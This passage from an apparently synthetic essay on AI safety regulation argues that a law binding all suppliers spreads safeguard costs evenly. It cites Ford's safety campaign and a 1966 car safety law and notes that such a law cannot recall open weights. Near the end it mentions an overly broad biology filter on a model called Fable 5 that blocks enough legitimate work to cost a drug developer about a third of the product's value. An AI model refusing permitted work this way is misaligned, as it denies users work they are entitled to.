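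A law that binds all suppliers deals with the problem more directly. If it required the safeguard in the first example, each of the 1,000 firms would still lose $100, but none could avoid the loss by switching to a careless supplier. Robert McNamara, who led Ford's safety campaign, warned colleagues that the government would intervene if carmakers didn't act, and Congress passed a federal car safety law in 1966. Anthropic seems to want common rules too, since Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as saying that it will slow its most advanced work only if the whole industry does.

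Such a law works only on suppliers it can reach, and it can't recall open weights that people have already downloaded. It could also make a bad restriction harder for buyers to avoid. If every supplier had to use a biology filter as broad as Fable 5's first one, the drug developer in the earlier example would lose about a third of the product's value whichever model it bought.
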